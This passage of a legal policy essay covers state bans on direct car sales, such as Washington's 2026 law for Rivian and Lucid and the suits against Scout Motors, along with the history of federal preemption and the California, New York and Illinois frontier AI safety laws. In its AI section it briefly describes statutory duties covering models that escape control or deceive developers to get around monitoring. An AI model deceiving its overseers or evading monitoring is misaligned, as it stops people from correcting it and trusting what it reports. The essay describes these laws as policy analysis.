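None of these statutes names Tesla. Washington State's 2014 law exempted any manufacturer that "held a vehicle dealer license in this state on January 1, 2014". Only Tesla did, and no other company could qualify later because the date had passed. For the next twelve years, Tesla was the only carmaker that could sell directly to customers from its own showrooms in Washington. Rivian and Lucid, which also sold electric cars directly, sent their Washington customers online or out of state.

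An exemption for one firm can leave later entrants worse off than before, because legislators sometimes pass it together with a wider ban. Mississippi's law used to stop manufacturers from treating dealers unfairly but did not expressly ban direct sales. In 2023, legislators banned direct sales but let Tesla keep its one shop. Georgia's 2015 law similarly extended the state's ban to electric carmakers without dealers while exempting Tesla. The head of Georgia's dealers' association said at the time, "Tesla is the first. Hopefully, it will be the last." Lucid is now challenging the Georgia law.

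Dealers seem to have wanted these closed lists more than Tesla did. Once Tesla has its shops in a state, though, it has less to gain from reform. It may still want a higher cap, but repealing the ban would mostly help its rivals. The companies still shut out are smaller and have to start again. Rivian (2025) sued Ohio's registrar of motor vehicles in federal court, asking to sell there "just like Apple sells iPhones and Tesla, Inc., sells Teslas". Ohio's ban looks arbitrary because the state has let Tesla sell directly for years. But under rational-basis review, a judge could easily find a reason for exempting only Tesla, such as not wanting to shut down a business that was already open.

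Colorado's 2020 exemption depends on what a manufacturer does rather than when it got a licence, so Rivian could enter the state without its own bill. This kind of exemption is fairer to newcomers, but people will argue about who qualifies.

### Washington's law for Rivian and Lucid

In 2025, a bill to let more electric carmakers sell directly to consumers in Washington State stalled in a House committee. The committee's chair, Amy Walen, owns car dealerships with her husband. Walen said that the bill lacked support in her own party and that the dealerships had nothing to do with its failure, according to Valley Record's *Rivian and Lucid could see direct-to-consumer car sales in WA* (2026).

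Washington's citizens can also propose laws and put them to a public vote. In January 2026 Rivian formed a committee to put a proposal on the November ballot. It would have needed 308,911 valid signatures by early July, according to Dailyfly's *EV Maker Rivian Pushes Voter Initiative*. Rivian gave the committee $4.5 million and promised more. Published accounts of the pledge range from $20 million to $40 million, and some people at the legislature had heard that Rivian would spend $50 million if it had to.

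The initiative never reached a ballot, but the threat of it was probably the main reason for the law that followed. After the legislative session had begun, the state's dealers' association negotiated privately with Rivian and Lucid, and on 19 February senators introduced the resulting bill. Its sponsor, Marko Liias, told Spokane Public Radio (*Tesla loses Washington loophole as Rivian, Lucid score direct deals*, 2026) that the initiative as drafted would have allowed direct sales "sort of broadly". If dealers had lost the vote, they could have faced direct sales by every electric carmaker, perhaps including Chinese ones some day, whereas the bill would add only two. The law firm Sidley writes more cautiously in *Washington State Allows Direct Sales of Electric Vehicles* that the compromise took shape at least partly to avoid the vote. Supporters also presented the bill as a response to the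 end of federal tax credits for electric cars, which may have won some votes but does not explain why dealers who had lobbied against the 2025 bill testified for this one.

Both houses passed the bill by large margins, the governor signed it on 24 March, and Rivian dropped its initiative. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6354* (2026) replaced the Tesla clause with a set of tests. A maker must

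- be incorporated in the United States,
- never have had a franchise agreement with a dealer,
- make only battery-electric cars,
- have run a service centre in Washington by 1 January 2026, and
- have had at least 300 of its cars on the state's register before that date.

Only Tesla, Rivian and Lucid qualify, whereas the earlier exemption covered one company. The last two tests again refer to a past date, so a new electric car maker can never pass them.

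They also guarded against an established carmaker gaining the right to sell directly by buying a company that has it. If Ford took control of Rivian, for example, Rivian would lose the right to run its own shops in Washington. Any carmaker that sells directly without qualifying owes $10,000 for each car. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6354* (2026), the first version of the bill would have let dealers raise a paperwork fee from $200 to $250 and pass only half of the increase to the state. The final law instead adds $25 to the state's title fee to fund transport projects and electric-car rebates for people on low incomes.

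Established carmakers, whom the dealers had left out of the talks, opposed the bill. Curt Augustine of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation told legislators that competitors selling the same product should follow the same rules. His group had opposed Tesla's exemption in 2014 because it correctly expected others to ask for one. Dailyfly's *Washington State set to Expand Direct-to-Consumer EV Sales Beyond Tesla* reported that he also predicted Chinese carmakers would sue for the same treatment. They might, but their equal protection claims, at least, would face the same lenient test under which Lucid lost in Texas. The alliance's opposition is consistent with its campaign against franchise laws at the Justice Department if its members mainly object to rivals being free of rules they must follow. Walen, the committee chair with the dealerships, also objected to the new law: "We shouldn't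 pick winners and losers and we're doing it again."

The alliance is also suing Washington State over its licensing rules, rather than its ban on direct sales. Only licensed dealers may solicit the sale of a car in the state. The Washington State Department of Licensing's *WSR 25-02-054* (2025) defines soliciting to include discussing a car's price, financing, availability or trade-in terms on someone else's behalf. It lets manufacturers show cars for "public education" if they post signs saying that the cars are not for sale. One objector warned that the rule could stop a manufacturer from showing prices and loan offers on a website it runs with its own dealers. The department replied in its *Concise Explanatory Statement* that it was only writing down its existing practice, and that the rule authorised neither direct sales nor test drives.

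The alliance sued in April 2025, and in June 2026 it urged the court to strike down this rule and one other as unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers, according to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Glasper et al* (2025). The case has little bearing on direct sales. If the alliance wins, Ford may be freer to advertise in Washington, but it will still need dealers to sell its cars.

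### Scout Motors and the question of affiliates

Scout Motors, which Volkswagen owns, plans to sell an electric pickup and an electric SUV directly to buyers. Scout has no franchised dealers, although Volkswagen has them all over the country. By late October 2026, Scout had not sold any vehicles but was the subject of lawsuits in at least five states.

The reasoning that Crane and Higginbotham applied to Tesla and Lucid only partly helps Scout. Scout has no dealers to undercut, but its owner, Volkswagen, does. If a new brand were enough to escape the ban, any established carmaker could launch one and sell its best new models directly. But Volkswagen dealers have never sold Scouts, so Volkswagen can't use Scout to undercut them on the same car, the tactic legislators originally feared. The dealers would like to sell Scouts, and part of what they stand to lose is a new product that Volkswagen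 never promised them.

California's dealers have got furthest in court. In 2023 the state amended its franchise law to bar a manufacturer from competing with its dealers "directly or indirectly through an affiliate". The California New Car Dealers Association sued Volkswagen and Scout, which was already taking $100 reservations from customers. On 30 March 2026 Cynthia Bashant, a federal judge in San Diego, refused to dismiss the main claims. According to the association's own account, *Federal Court Allows CNCDA Lawsuit Against Volkswagen and Scout Motors to Proceed*, she held that Scout was an affiliate whether or not Volkswagen had told it what to do. Scout argued that the law applied only once someone had completed a sale, but she thought that taking reservations was already competing for sales. She also rejected Scout's arguments that its state licences protected it and that the dealers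 were really challenging the licensing department's authority.

The judge also noted that while legislators were considering the 2023 amendment, Scout's own general counsel had acknowledged that it could prohibit the company's plans.

Lee (2026) reported in *Scout Hasn't Sold a Car Yet* that in October the judge rejected another attempt by Volkswagen and Scout to end the case. She ruled that the dealers may pursue their claims, not that either company broke the law. But what counts as an "affiliate" is a legal question, and her answer leaves Volkswagen little room to argue that it isn't one, since it clearly owns Scout.

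Colorado's regulators reached the opposite result under a different statute. On 16 December 2025 the state's Motor Vehicle Dealer Board voted 6–2 to license Scout, accepting it as an electric-only maker with no franchised dealers. Six of the board's nine seats belong to dealers, three selling new cars and three selling used cars, so at least three dealers must have voted for Scout, though possibly only used-car dealers did. This is some evidence against the fear Tesla raised in Louisiana that a board with dealers on it will always keep new competitors out.

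On 20 January 2026 ten Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche dealerships asked a Denver court to review Colorado's decision to give Scout Motors a dealer license. According to CBT News' *Colorado dealers sue state over Scout Motors dealer license approval*, they argue that Scout is not electric-only because it plans to offer a version with a range extender, a petrol engine that recharges the battery, which they say makes the car a plug-in hybrid. They also argue that Scout is Volkswagen's "alter ego", a separate company in name only, and so already has dealers in Colorado. Scout could defeat the first argument by dropping that version, though it might lose customers who worry about running out of charge. The outcome of the second is harder to predict. Colorado's exemption depends on whether a maker has dealers for the same line of cars, and no Volkswagen dealer has ever had a franchise for Scouts.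 Unlike dealers in California and Florida, the Colorado dealers are suing the state, not the companies. The case was still going on in October.

The wording of Florida's 2023 law is worse for Scout because it bars a manufacturer from running dealerships if the company has distributed any line of cars through independent dealers. Scout therefore has to persuade the court that it and Volkswagen are different manufacturers. A class action in Virginia also challenges Scout's plans.

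Washington's dealers sued Scout in federal court on 29 June 2026, less than three weeks after the state's new exemption took effect. They say Scout's plans would harm the state's nearly 30 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche dealerships, according to CBT News' *Washington dealers sue Scout Motors over direct-to-consumer sales*. Scout's link to Volkswagen matters less in Washington than in California, because Washington's ban covers a manufacturer that competes with dealers of any make. Scout can't use the new exemption, because it had not sold any cars and so could not have had 300 on the state's register by January. A range extender would also disqualify it.

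## When Congress has overridden or reinforced state distribution laws

Rivian, Lucid and Scout have had to fight state by state because no federal law governs who may sell a new car. Congress could pass one, since car sales are interstate commerce. It has overridden several other state rules about how goods reach buyers, and has also passed laws that helped states and local sellers enforce existing rules.

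### Ending a petrol-station franchise

In the 1970s many petrol station operators leased their stations from the oil company whose fuel they sold, so an operator who lost the franchise lost the business. Oil companies used the threat of termination to make operators follow their marketing policies. Several states passed laws limiting terminations, and a federal bill, the Gasoline Dealers' Protection Act of 1975, would have protected operators nationwide.

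Oil companies came to accept a federal franchise law because they disliked the state ones more. Senator Henry Jackson said in 1978 that the patchwork of state laws had become such a burden that suppliers would take federal restrictions "in return for uniformity of laws across the nation". That June Congress passed the Petroleum Marketing Practices Act, which lets a supplier end a franchise only after giving notice and only on certain grounds, such as the operator breaking a term that was "both reasonable and of material significance". In return, no state may apply its own rule on ending or renewing a franchise unless the rule is "the same as" the federal one, so states can't give operators more or less protection on that subject than the act does.

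Byron Darling lost a Connecticut protection to federal law. In 1985 he took over a Mobil station in Bethel under a lease that required him to stay open 24 hours a day. After two months of losing money between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., he began closing overnight. Mobil ended his franchise, although Connecticut barred suppliers from ending a franchise over closures during hours the operator could show were unprofitable. In *Darling III v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1989), the Second Circuit compared Connecticut's statute with the federal one clause by clause. Connecticut's general test for termination survived because it matched the federal test. Its list of grounds that could never justify termination had no federal counterpart, so it was preempted, and Mobil's decision had to be judged under federal law alone.

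Darling argued that states should be free to give operators more protection, because protecting them was the act's main purpose. That was its main purpose, but Congress also wanted uniform rules, and the phrase "the same as" does not allow a state law that differs from the act, even if it is better for operators.

The act covers little beyond termination and renewal. It left in place laws like Maryland's ban on refiner-owned stations, which the Supreme Court upheld the same month Congress passed the act. Puerto Rico's legislators restricted suppliers' control of the convenience stores at fuel stations, and in March 2026 suppliers there argued that the act gave them a right to structure their franchises without local interference. According to the law firm Buchalter's *Puerto Rico Energy, LLC v. Commonwealth of Puerto Rico* (2026), a federal judge disagreed because the act exists mainly to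 protect operators. A similar statute for cars would govern when Ford could drop a dealer, but it would not let Lucid sell cars in Texas.

### Tobacco deliveries and the words "related to"

In 1978, Congress protected its deregulation of the airlines by barring state laws "relating to" their rates, routes or services. In 1994, it gave trucking companies nearly the same protection by barring state laws "related to a price, route, or service". Many states had been setting rates for hauling goods within their borders or limiting who could do it, and large delivery companies wanted those rules gone.

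Maine then passed a law in 2003 to stop teenagers from buying cigarettes by mail. A retailer shipping tobacco had to use a delivery company that would give the parcel only to the adult who ordered it, get a signature, and check photo identification if the buyer was under 27. Maine also treated a delivery company as knowing that a parcel contained tobacco if it carried a licensed retailer's mark or if the sender was on the attorney general's list of unlicensed sellers. Carrier associations sued, and the federal government supported them.

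The trucking associations challenging Maine's law won without a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Ass'n* (2008). In a 1992 case about airline advertising, the Court had decided that the preemption phrase in the airline law covered state laws with a significant effect on fares or services, even if the effect was indirect or the law was consistent with federal policy. Congress knew about that decision when it copied the phrase for trucks. Maine's first rule applied to shops, but carriers would have had to provide the checking service. Allowing that rule would have let every other state require services of its own.

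Maine replied that it was protecting children's health. The 1994 act lists exceptions, including one for vehicle safety, but none for public health. The state had better evidence in a congressional report, which listed nine states with similar tobacco laws among those that did not regulate trucking prices, routes or services, but the justices thought Congress had not really considered the question. Maine also argued that if a state could ban tobacco deliveries outright, it could attach conditions to them. The Court answered that this reasoning would let a state regulate any part of the trucking business through a product it could ban.

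The 1992 decision made the ruling hard to avoid. The result was still odd, because the federal government's lawyers suggested that Maine could ban all remote tobacco sales, which would burden sellers far more than an identity check at the door. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the outcome but doubted that the drafters of the trucking law had foreseen its effect on teenage smoking, and she asked Congress to fill the gap.

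The Congressional Research Service's *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Association* (2008) noted that bills on remote tobacco sales were already pending, and two years later Congress passed the *Prevent All Cigarette Trafficking Act of 2009* (2010). Remote sellers must now check a buyer's age against a database and use a delivery method that requires an adult's signature and photo identification. They must also pay the tax of the buyer's state before shipping and obey that state's tobacco laws as if the sale had happened there. States may sue sellers in federal court for money and injunctions. States still may not require carriers themselves to check identity, but Congress confirmed that they may ban home delivery of tobacco.

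Most of the organised interests got something from this law. Carriers still did not have to follow fifty sets of state delivery rules, and those covered by earlier settlements with New York, such as UPS and FedEx, were exempt from some of the new federal duties. Local shops benefited from stricter rules on their online rivals. Congress listed "unfair competition from illegal sales" among its reasons, and when a seller challenged the act, the National Association of Convenience Stores filed a brief supporting the government, according to the D.C. Circuit.

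### Wine commercials on cable television

A federal agency can also displace state law. Oklahoma banned most alcohol advertising and made local television stations block out wine commercials, but it did not apply the ban to newspapers and magazines printed out of state or, until 1980, to cable companies. That year the state's attorney general decided that cable companies had to delete wine commercials from the out-of-state channels they carried, and a state official warned that those who did not would be prosecuted. The companies sued, partly on free-speech grounds. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, told the Supreme Court that Oklahoma was interfering with federal cable rules, and the justices asked both sides to argue preemption as well.

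The FCC required cable companies to carry some nearby stations in full, including the commercials. An Oklahoma company that carried a Kansas station therefore risked prosecution if it showed the wine adverts and broke federal rules if it cut them. Companies could drop more distant channels, but the FCC wanted viewers to have them. In *Capital Cities Cable v. Crisp* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law displaced Oklahoma's ban on wine adverts on all these channels, and that an agency's regulations preempt state law just as a statute does.

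Oklahoma's fallback argument was the Twenty-first Amendment. The justices weighed the state and federal interests and said the amendment mainly protects a state's power to decide whether to allow alcohol to be imported or sold, and how to organise its distribution. A rule about television was not closely related to those powers, and Oklahoma had weakened its case by allowing beer commercials and magazine adverts.

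By the same reasoning, Congress would find it harder to open up alcohol sales than car sales. A federal law that let wine shops ship into every state would limit states' power over the distribution system itself, which the Court described as central. Congress might still prevail because it can regulate interstate trade in alcohol, but states would have a constitutional argument that they lack when defending a ban on factory-owned showrooms.

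### Federal help for state alcohol laws

Congress has mostly helped states control alcohol distribution. In the late nineteenth century, a state could close its saloons, but its residents could still order liquor by rail from states where it was legal, because the Supreme Court treated those shipments as interstate commerce beyond the state's reach. Congress responded in 1890 with the Wilson Act, which made liquor from other states subject to the same laws as liquor made in the state once it arrived. The courts read "arrived" narrowly, so mail-order sales continued. In 1913, Congress passed the Webb-Kenyon Act over President Taft's veto, banning shipments of alcohol into a state in violation of that state's law.

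Temperance campaigners had asked for the Webb-Kenyon Act of 1913. The local liquor trade had little to gain from it, since in a dry state it had no legal business to protect. After Prohibition, though, states that licensed wholesalers and shops could use the act against outside sellers. The Twenty-first Amendment borrowed much of the act's wording, so the decision in *Granholm* depended partly on what Congress had meant in 1913.

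The 1913 act did not give states a practical way to stop distant sellers. In March 1999 the Senate Judiciary Committee (1999) held a hearing on mail-order alcohol that covered sales to minors, consumer fraud and labelling, and considered letting state attorneys general sue in federal court. Wholesalers supported the idea, and Congress adopted it in October 2000 as part of a much larger act on human trafficking and violence against women. An attorney general who has reasonable cause to believe that someone is shipping alcohol illegally can ask a federal judge for an injunction but not for money, as the wholesalers' association WSWA explains in *The 21st Amendment Enforcement Act* (2022).

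Supporters of direct shipping had meanwhile won a concession. The House had approved an amendment by Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia congressman, that would have stopped states from using the new power to enforce unconstitutionally discriminatory laws. In the final version, Congress instead limited the power to state laws that validly exercise the Twenty-first Amendment, and added that it was not giving the states "any additional power". The law professor Todd Zywicki, a critic of shipping bans, argued that this wording meant the same thing in more general terms. He is probably right, because a state cannot validly exercise the Twenty-first Amendment through a law that discriminates unconstitutionally. Wholesalers therefore got a better way to enforce shipping laws but no protection against a case like *Granholm* or the one that Ohio lost in 2026.

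In 2002 Congress made a small exception for wineries, codified alongside the Webb-Kenyon Act in the U.S. Code's *Transportation in Interstate Commerce*. While federal safety restrictions on airline passengers are in force, a visitor who buys wine at a winery may have it shipped home to another state. The wine must be for personal use, an adult must sign for it, and the visitor must have been legally able to carry it into that state. Juanita Swedenburg wanted to make this kind of sale to tourists at her Virginia winery, but the exception did not cover customers who ordered from home.

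### Federal help for car dealers

The same 2002 statute, a Justice Department funding act, contained a provision for car dealers. Some manufacturers had begun writing contracts that sent disputes with dealers to private arbitration instead of the state boards and courts, where franchise laws gave dealers an advantage. States could do little about this because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. In 1990, a federal appeals court used it to strike down a Virginia law meant to protect dealers, in a case brought by General Motors' Saturn company.

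At dealers' urging, Congress allowed a manufacturer and a dealer to arbitrate a dispute only if both agree in writing after it arises. This strengthened state franchise laws by removing a federal obstacle to them. Congress did not restrict the arbitration clauses that dealers often put in their own contracts with car buyers.

Dealers needed help again in 2009, when General Motors and Chrysler went through bankruptcy and set out to drop some of them. Bankruptcy law let the companies escape contracts that state franchise laws would have protected. Chrysler ended 789 of them within weeks, with the bankruptcy judge's approval. Dealers lobbied to get their franchises back, and that December Congress used the 2010 spending act to give those who had lost them a right to binding arbitration. The arbitrator had to weigh the interests of the dealer, the manufacturer and the public. A dealer who won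 would get the manufacturer's usual offer of a new franchise, but no damages.

In March 2010, before most of the hearings had taken place, General Motors offered to take back 661 dealers. But Congress had created a single federal procedure for two companies rather than reviving the state laws that bankruptcy had displaced, and it left future bankruptcies to the ordinary rules.

### Requests that Congress did not grant

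After *Granholm*, producers and retailers began challenging other state alcohol laws under the Commerce Clause and antitrust law. The National Beer Wholesalers Association wanted Congress to make such suits harder to win, and in 2010 Bill Delahunt, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Comprehensive Alcohol Regulatory Effectiveness (CARE) Act. The bill would have required courts to presume state alcohol laws valid and put a heavy burden of proof on challengers.

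More than a hundred members of the House sponsored the first bill, but wineries, brewers and distillers opposed it. Later versions, including one that Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican, introduced in 2011, kept a ban on discrimination against out-of-state producers but did not extend that protection to out-of-state shops. Had the 2011 version passed, House of Glunz would probably have lost in Ohio. Neither the first bill nor the 2011 version reached a floor vote.

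Efforts to override direct-sales bans had even less success. More than 138,000 people signed a petition on the White House website asking the administration to let Tesla sell its cars in every state. In July 2014 Dan Utech, an energy adviser to President Obama, replied that overriding the state laws "would require an act of Congress", but he did not propose one, and Congress did not pass one.

### The Justice Department's request for comments

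In August 2025 the Department of Justice, working with the president's National Economic Council, requested comments on which state laws were harmful, whether new federal legislation or regulation could deal with them, and which agency had the expertise. Officials quoted an earlier presidential order on energy that criticised "projecting the regulatory preferences of a few States into all States".

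That criticism fits some state laws much better than others. A Texas ban on direct sales hurts Lucid's business in Texas but does not change how Lucid sells cars in Colorado. A rule that affects how a company designs a product for the whole country is closer to what the order described. The Florida Attorney General (2025) complained that California was using its laws to "commandeer our Nation's energy policy", so at least one state was asking Washington to restrain another. A Cato Institute comment focused on state laws about privacy, AI and online speech.

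The think tank ITIF covered AI, alcohol and car dealers in one submission and asked for different remedies in each field. For AI, it wanted Congress to revive a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as a standalone measure, to allow time to write a national framework. Legislators had just removed the moratorium from a budget bill. For cars, ITIF wanted federal competition agencies to urge states to repeal their bans, or Congress to override them. For alcohol, it asked only that the agencies urge states to allow reasonable amounts of direct shipping. This may reflect the Twenty-first Amendment's protection of state power, though ITIF did not give that reason.

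ITIF's evidence was also uneven. It wrote that dealerships can add up to 30% to the price of a car, and attributed the figure to the Justice Department rather than to Bodisch. Even if the figure is right, it is the cost of distribution, not the amount that direct sales would save, because a manufacturer with its own shops still has to store, show and deliver cars. Bodisch cited a saving of 8.6%. ITIF also cited savings of up to 21% on "many popular wines", but the Federal Trade Commission's staff had found that figure only for bottles costing more than $40.

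ITIF did not estimate the cost of state AI laws and instead argued by comparison with privacy laws. It had calculated in 2022 that if every state passed its own privacy law, businesses would pay $98 billion to $112 billion a year to comply with other states' laws, compared with $6 billion a year under a single federal law. Privacy laws can apply to any sizeable business with customer records, whereas a law on frontier developers applies to a handful of companies, so the comparison is of little help in estimating the cost of AI safety laws in particular.

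The history of petrol stations is also some evidence against ITIF's argument that a moratorium would give Congress "space". According to Senator Jackson, the oil companies accepted federal limits because state laws were already a nuisance to them. If Congress had first suspended the state laws for ten years, the companies would have had much less reason to agree to a federal law.

Action on the department's request differed across the three fields. The White House followed it with an order against state AI laws, which a later section covers. But states kept enforcing their dealer franchise laws and three-tier systems, and carmakers and wine shops were still fighting them in court in 2026.

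### Whether Congress sides with local sellers

Car dealers, wholesalers and shopkeepers have businesses in nearly every congressional district, so one might expect Congress to side with them. The table shows what they gained or lost from the main measures.

| Year | Measure | Main supporters | Result for local sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Webb-Kenyon Act | Temperance campaigners | Little at stake in dry states |
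| 1978 | Petroleum Marketing Practices Act | Station operators, later oil companies | Federal protection, but a ceiling on state protection |
| 1994 | Preemption of state trucking rules | Large delivery companies | Local hauliers lost state protection |
| 2000 | Federal suits against alcohol shippers | Wholesalers | Gained |
| 2002 | Limit on arbitration with carmakers | Car dealers | Gained |
| 2002 | Shipping for winery visitors | Wineries | Lost a little |
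| 2009 | Arbitration for dropped GM and Chrysler dealers | Car dealers | Gained |
| 2010 | Rules for remote tobacco sellers | Shops, states and health groups | Gained |
| 2010–11 | CARE Act bills | Beer wholesalers | Failed |

Local sellers have clearly done well in Congress, and car dealers best of all. But the trucking law is a serious counterexample, because Congress removed state rules that had protected many small hauliers from competition. Airline deregulation is another, although the airlines that opposed it were national companies. In both cases Congress had come to blame regulation for high prices, and organised businesses or reformers were pressing for the change. Many people petitioned in support of Tesla, but in 2014 the established carmakers were not backing them.

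Narrower requests also seem to have fared better. The dealers' two arbitration provisions and the wholesalers' right to an injunction each dealt with one specific problem, and Congress included all three in larger bills that had other reasons to pass. The CARE Act bills would have changed how judges treated nearly every state alcohol law, and producers opposed them. Large businesses also opposed the dealers' requests, but General Motors and Chrysler were in a poor position to resist in 2009, months after a federal rescue.

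Congressional inaction explains much of the rest. Dealers have never had to win a vote in Congress to keep their bans on direct sales, while Tesla would have had to win one in each house to override them. Inaction worked against the beer wholesalers, however, when they needed a new law.

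## What state AI safety laws require and whom they favour

Congress has not written safety rules for the most capable AI models, so the only rules come from three states. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and legislators replaced its text the following March. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Legislators in New York and Illinois copied long passages of California's text, including most of the definitions. Dealer laws, by contrast, differ from state to state because each legislature struck its own bargain with Tesla.

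### Who has to comply

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days of running non-stop to reach that number. New York and Illinois use the same figure. A start-up that adapts another company's model with a little computing of its own is probably not covered, because the threshold applies to a company's own computing.

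Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The RAISE Act at first defined large developers by computing, but the 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a big company can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Car dealers are still suing Volkswagen over a roughly similar use of a subsidiary.

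A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with twice the threshold amount of computing must publish a short report when it releases the model. The report includes such facts as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. The start-up must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) emphasized that New York's incident reporting covers both large and small developers. But in all three states the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, so the start-up's duty to report has little force.

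A company with $5 billion in revenue that stays just under the computing threshold has no duties. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day be dangerous enough to need a further law. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

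### What large developers must do

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

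The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles models it uses only in-house. The company must follow its own framework. None of the laws defines how much risk is acceptable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

If a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, and the developer skips a test, the state can fine it. A rival that promised only to consider outside testing could lawfully skip the test. Careful developers therefore give the state more to enforce, so every developer has some reason to promise less. Publicity partly offsets this incentive, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new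 version and its reasons within 30 days.

The incident reporting requirements are narrower than they sound. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. They would apparently not have to report a foreign government copying the weights if no one was hurt. They must also report loss of control only if someone is hurt. However, they must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even before any harm occurs, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

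The public will not see these reports, because each state exempts them from its public records law. The states will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few large developers, officials may find it hard to say anything useful about an incident without identifying the developer.

Large developers must also send the states a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house, normally every three months. This may be the most valuable provision, because outsiders have no other way to learn about unreleased models.

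The California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on what they have done about a complaint. Other employees who noticed the same danger would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause.

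### Audits and registration

Only Illinois requires audits. California's legislators removed a clause from SB 53 that would have required them from 2030, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to do so on its premises and without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

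The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means keeping the commitments in its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every year.

New York and Illinois also make large developers register and pay a share of the state's oversight costs. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a separate unit, which was still hiring, to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

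### Conflicts and duplicate paperwork

The table compares a large developer's duties under the three laws. The last column shows what each difference means for a company that has to obey all three.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | None after 2028 |
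| Published framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | One document can serve all three |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | The shortest deadline governs |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Summaries of in-house risks | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | Duplicate filing |
| Registration and fee | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year | Duplicate filing and two fees |
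| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | One extra duty |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | One policy can serve all three |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher exposure for repeat offenders |

Despite these differences, a developer can obey all the laws at once. It can post one framework on one website and report every incident by the shortest deadline. The duplicated work is modest. In a year without incidents, a developer on the normal schedule would send twelve in-house summaries, four to each state, and renew one or two registrations. The incident forms require nearly the same facts, so even in a week with an incident, most of the extra work would be copying.

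Law firms disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act adds to an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. The second description fits the texts better. The laws could become more of a patchwork, though, because New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation and each state can change its definitions independently.

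A second bill proposed in New York would widen the gap. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported in November that the bill would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power that AI companies use. If New York accepted only auditors it had licensed, a developer might have to pay for separate audits in New York and Illinois.

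States could reduce some of the duplication themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that they share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Under their statutes, California and New York may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The Illinois Senate's version would extend this option to the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires audits.

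California and Illinois legislators have accepted the argument for uniform rules on frontier AI within their own states. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county law on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois bars local governments from regulating frontier models. These provisions don't show that Congress should override state laws.

### The case that these laws do not protect incumbents

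An AI safety law is nearly the opposite of a dealer law in its design. The Texas ban exempts the dealers already in business and shuts out Lucid. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the leading companies and leaves most newcomers alone, and the legislature wrote in the law's findings that it aims to avoid burdening smaller companies.

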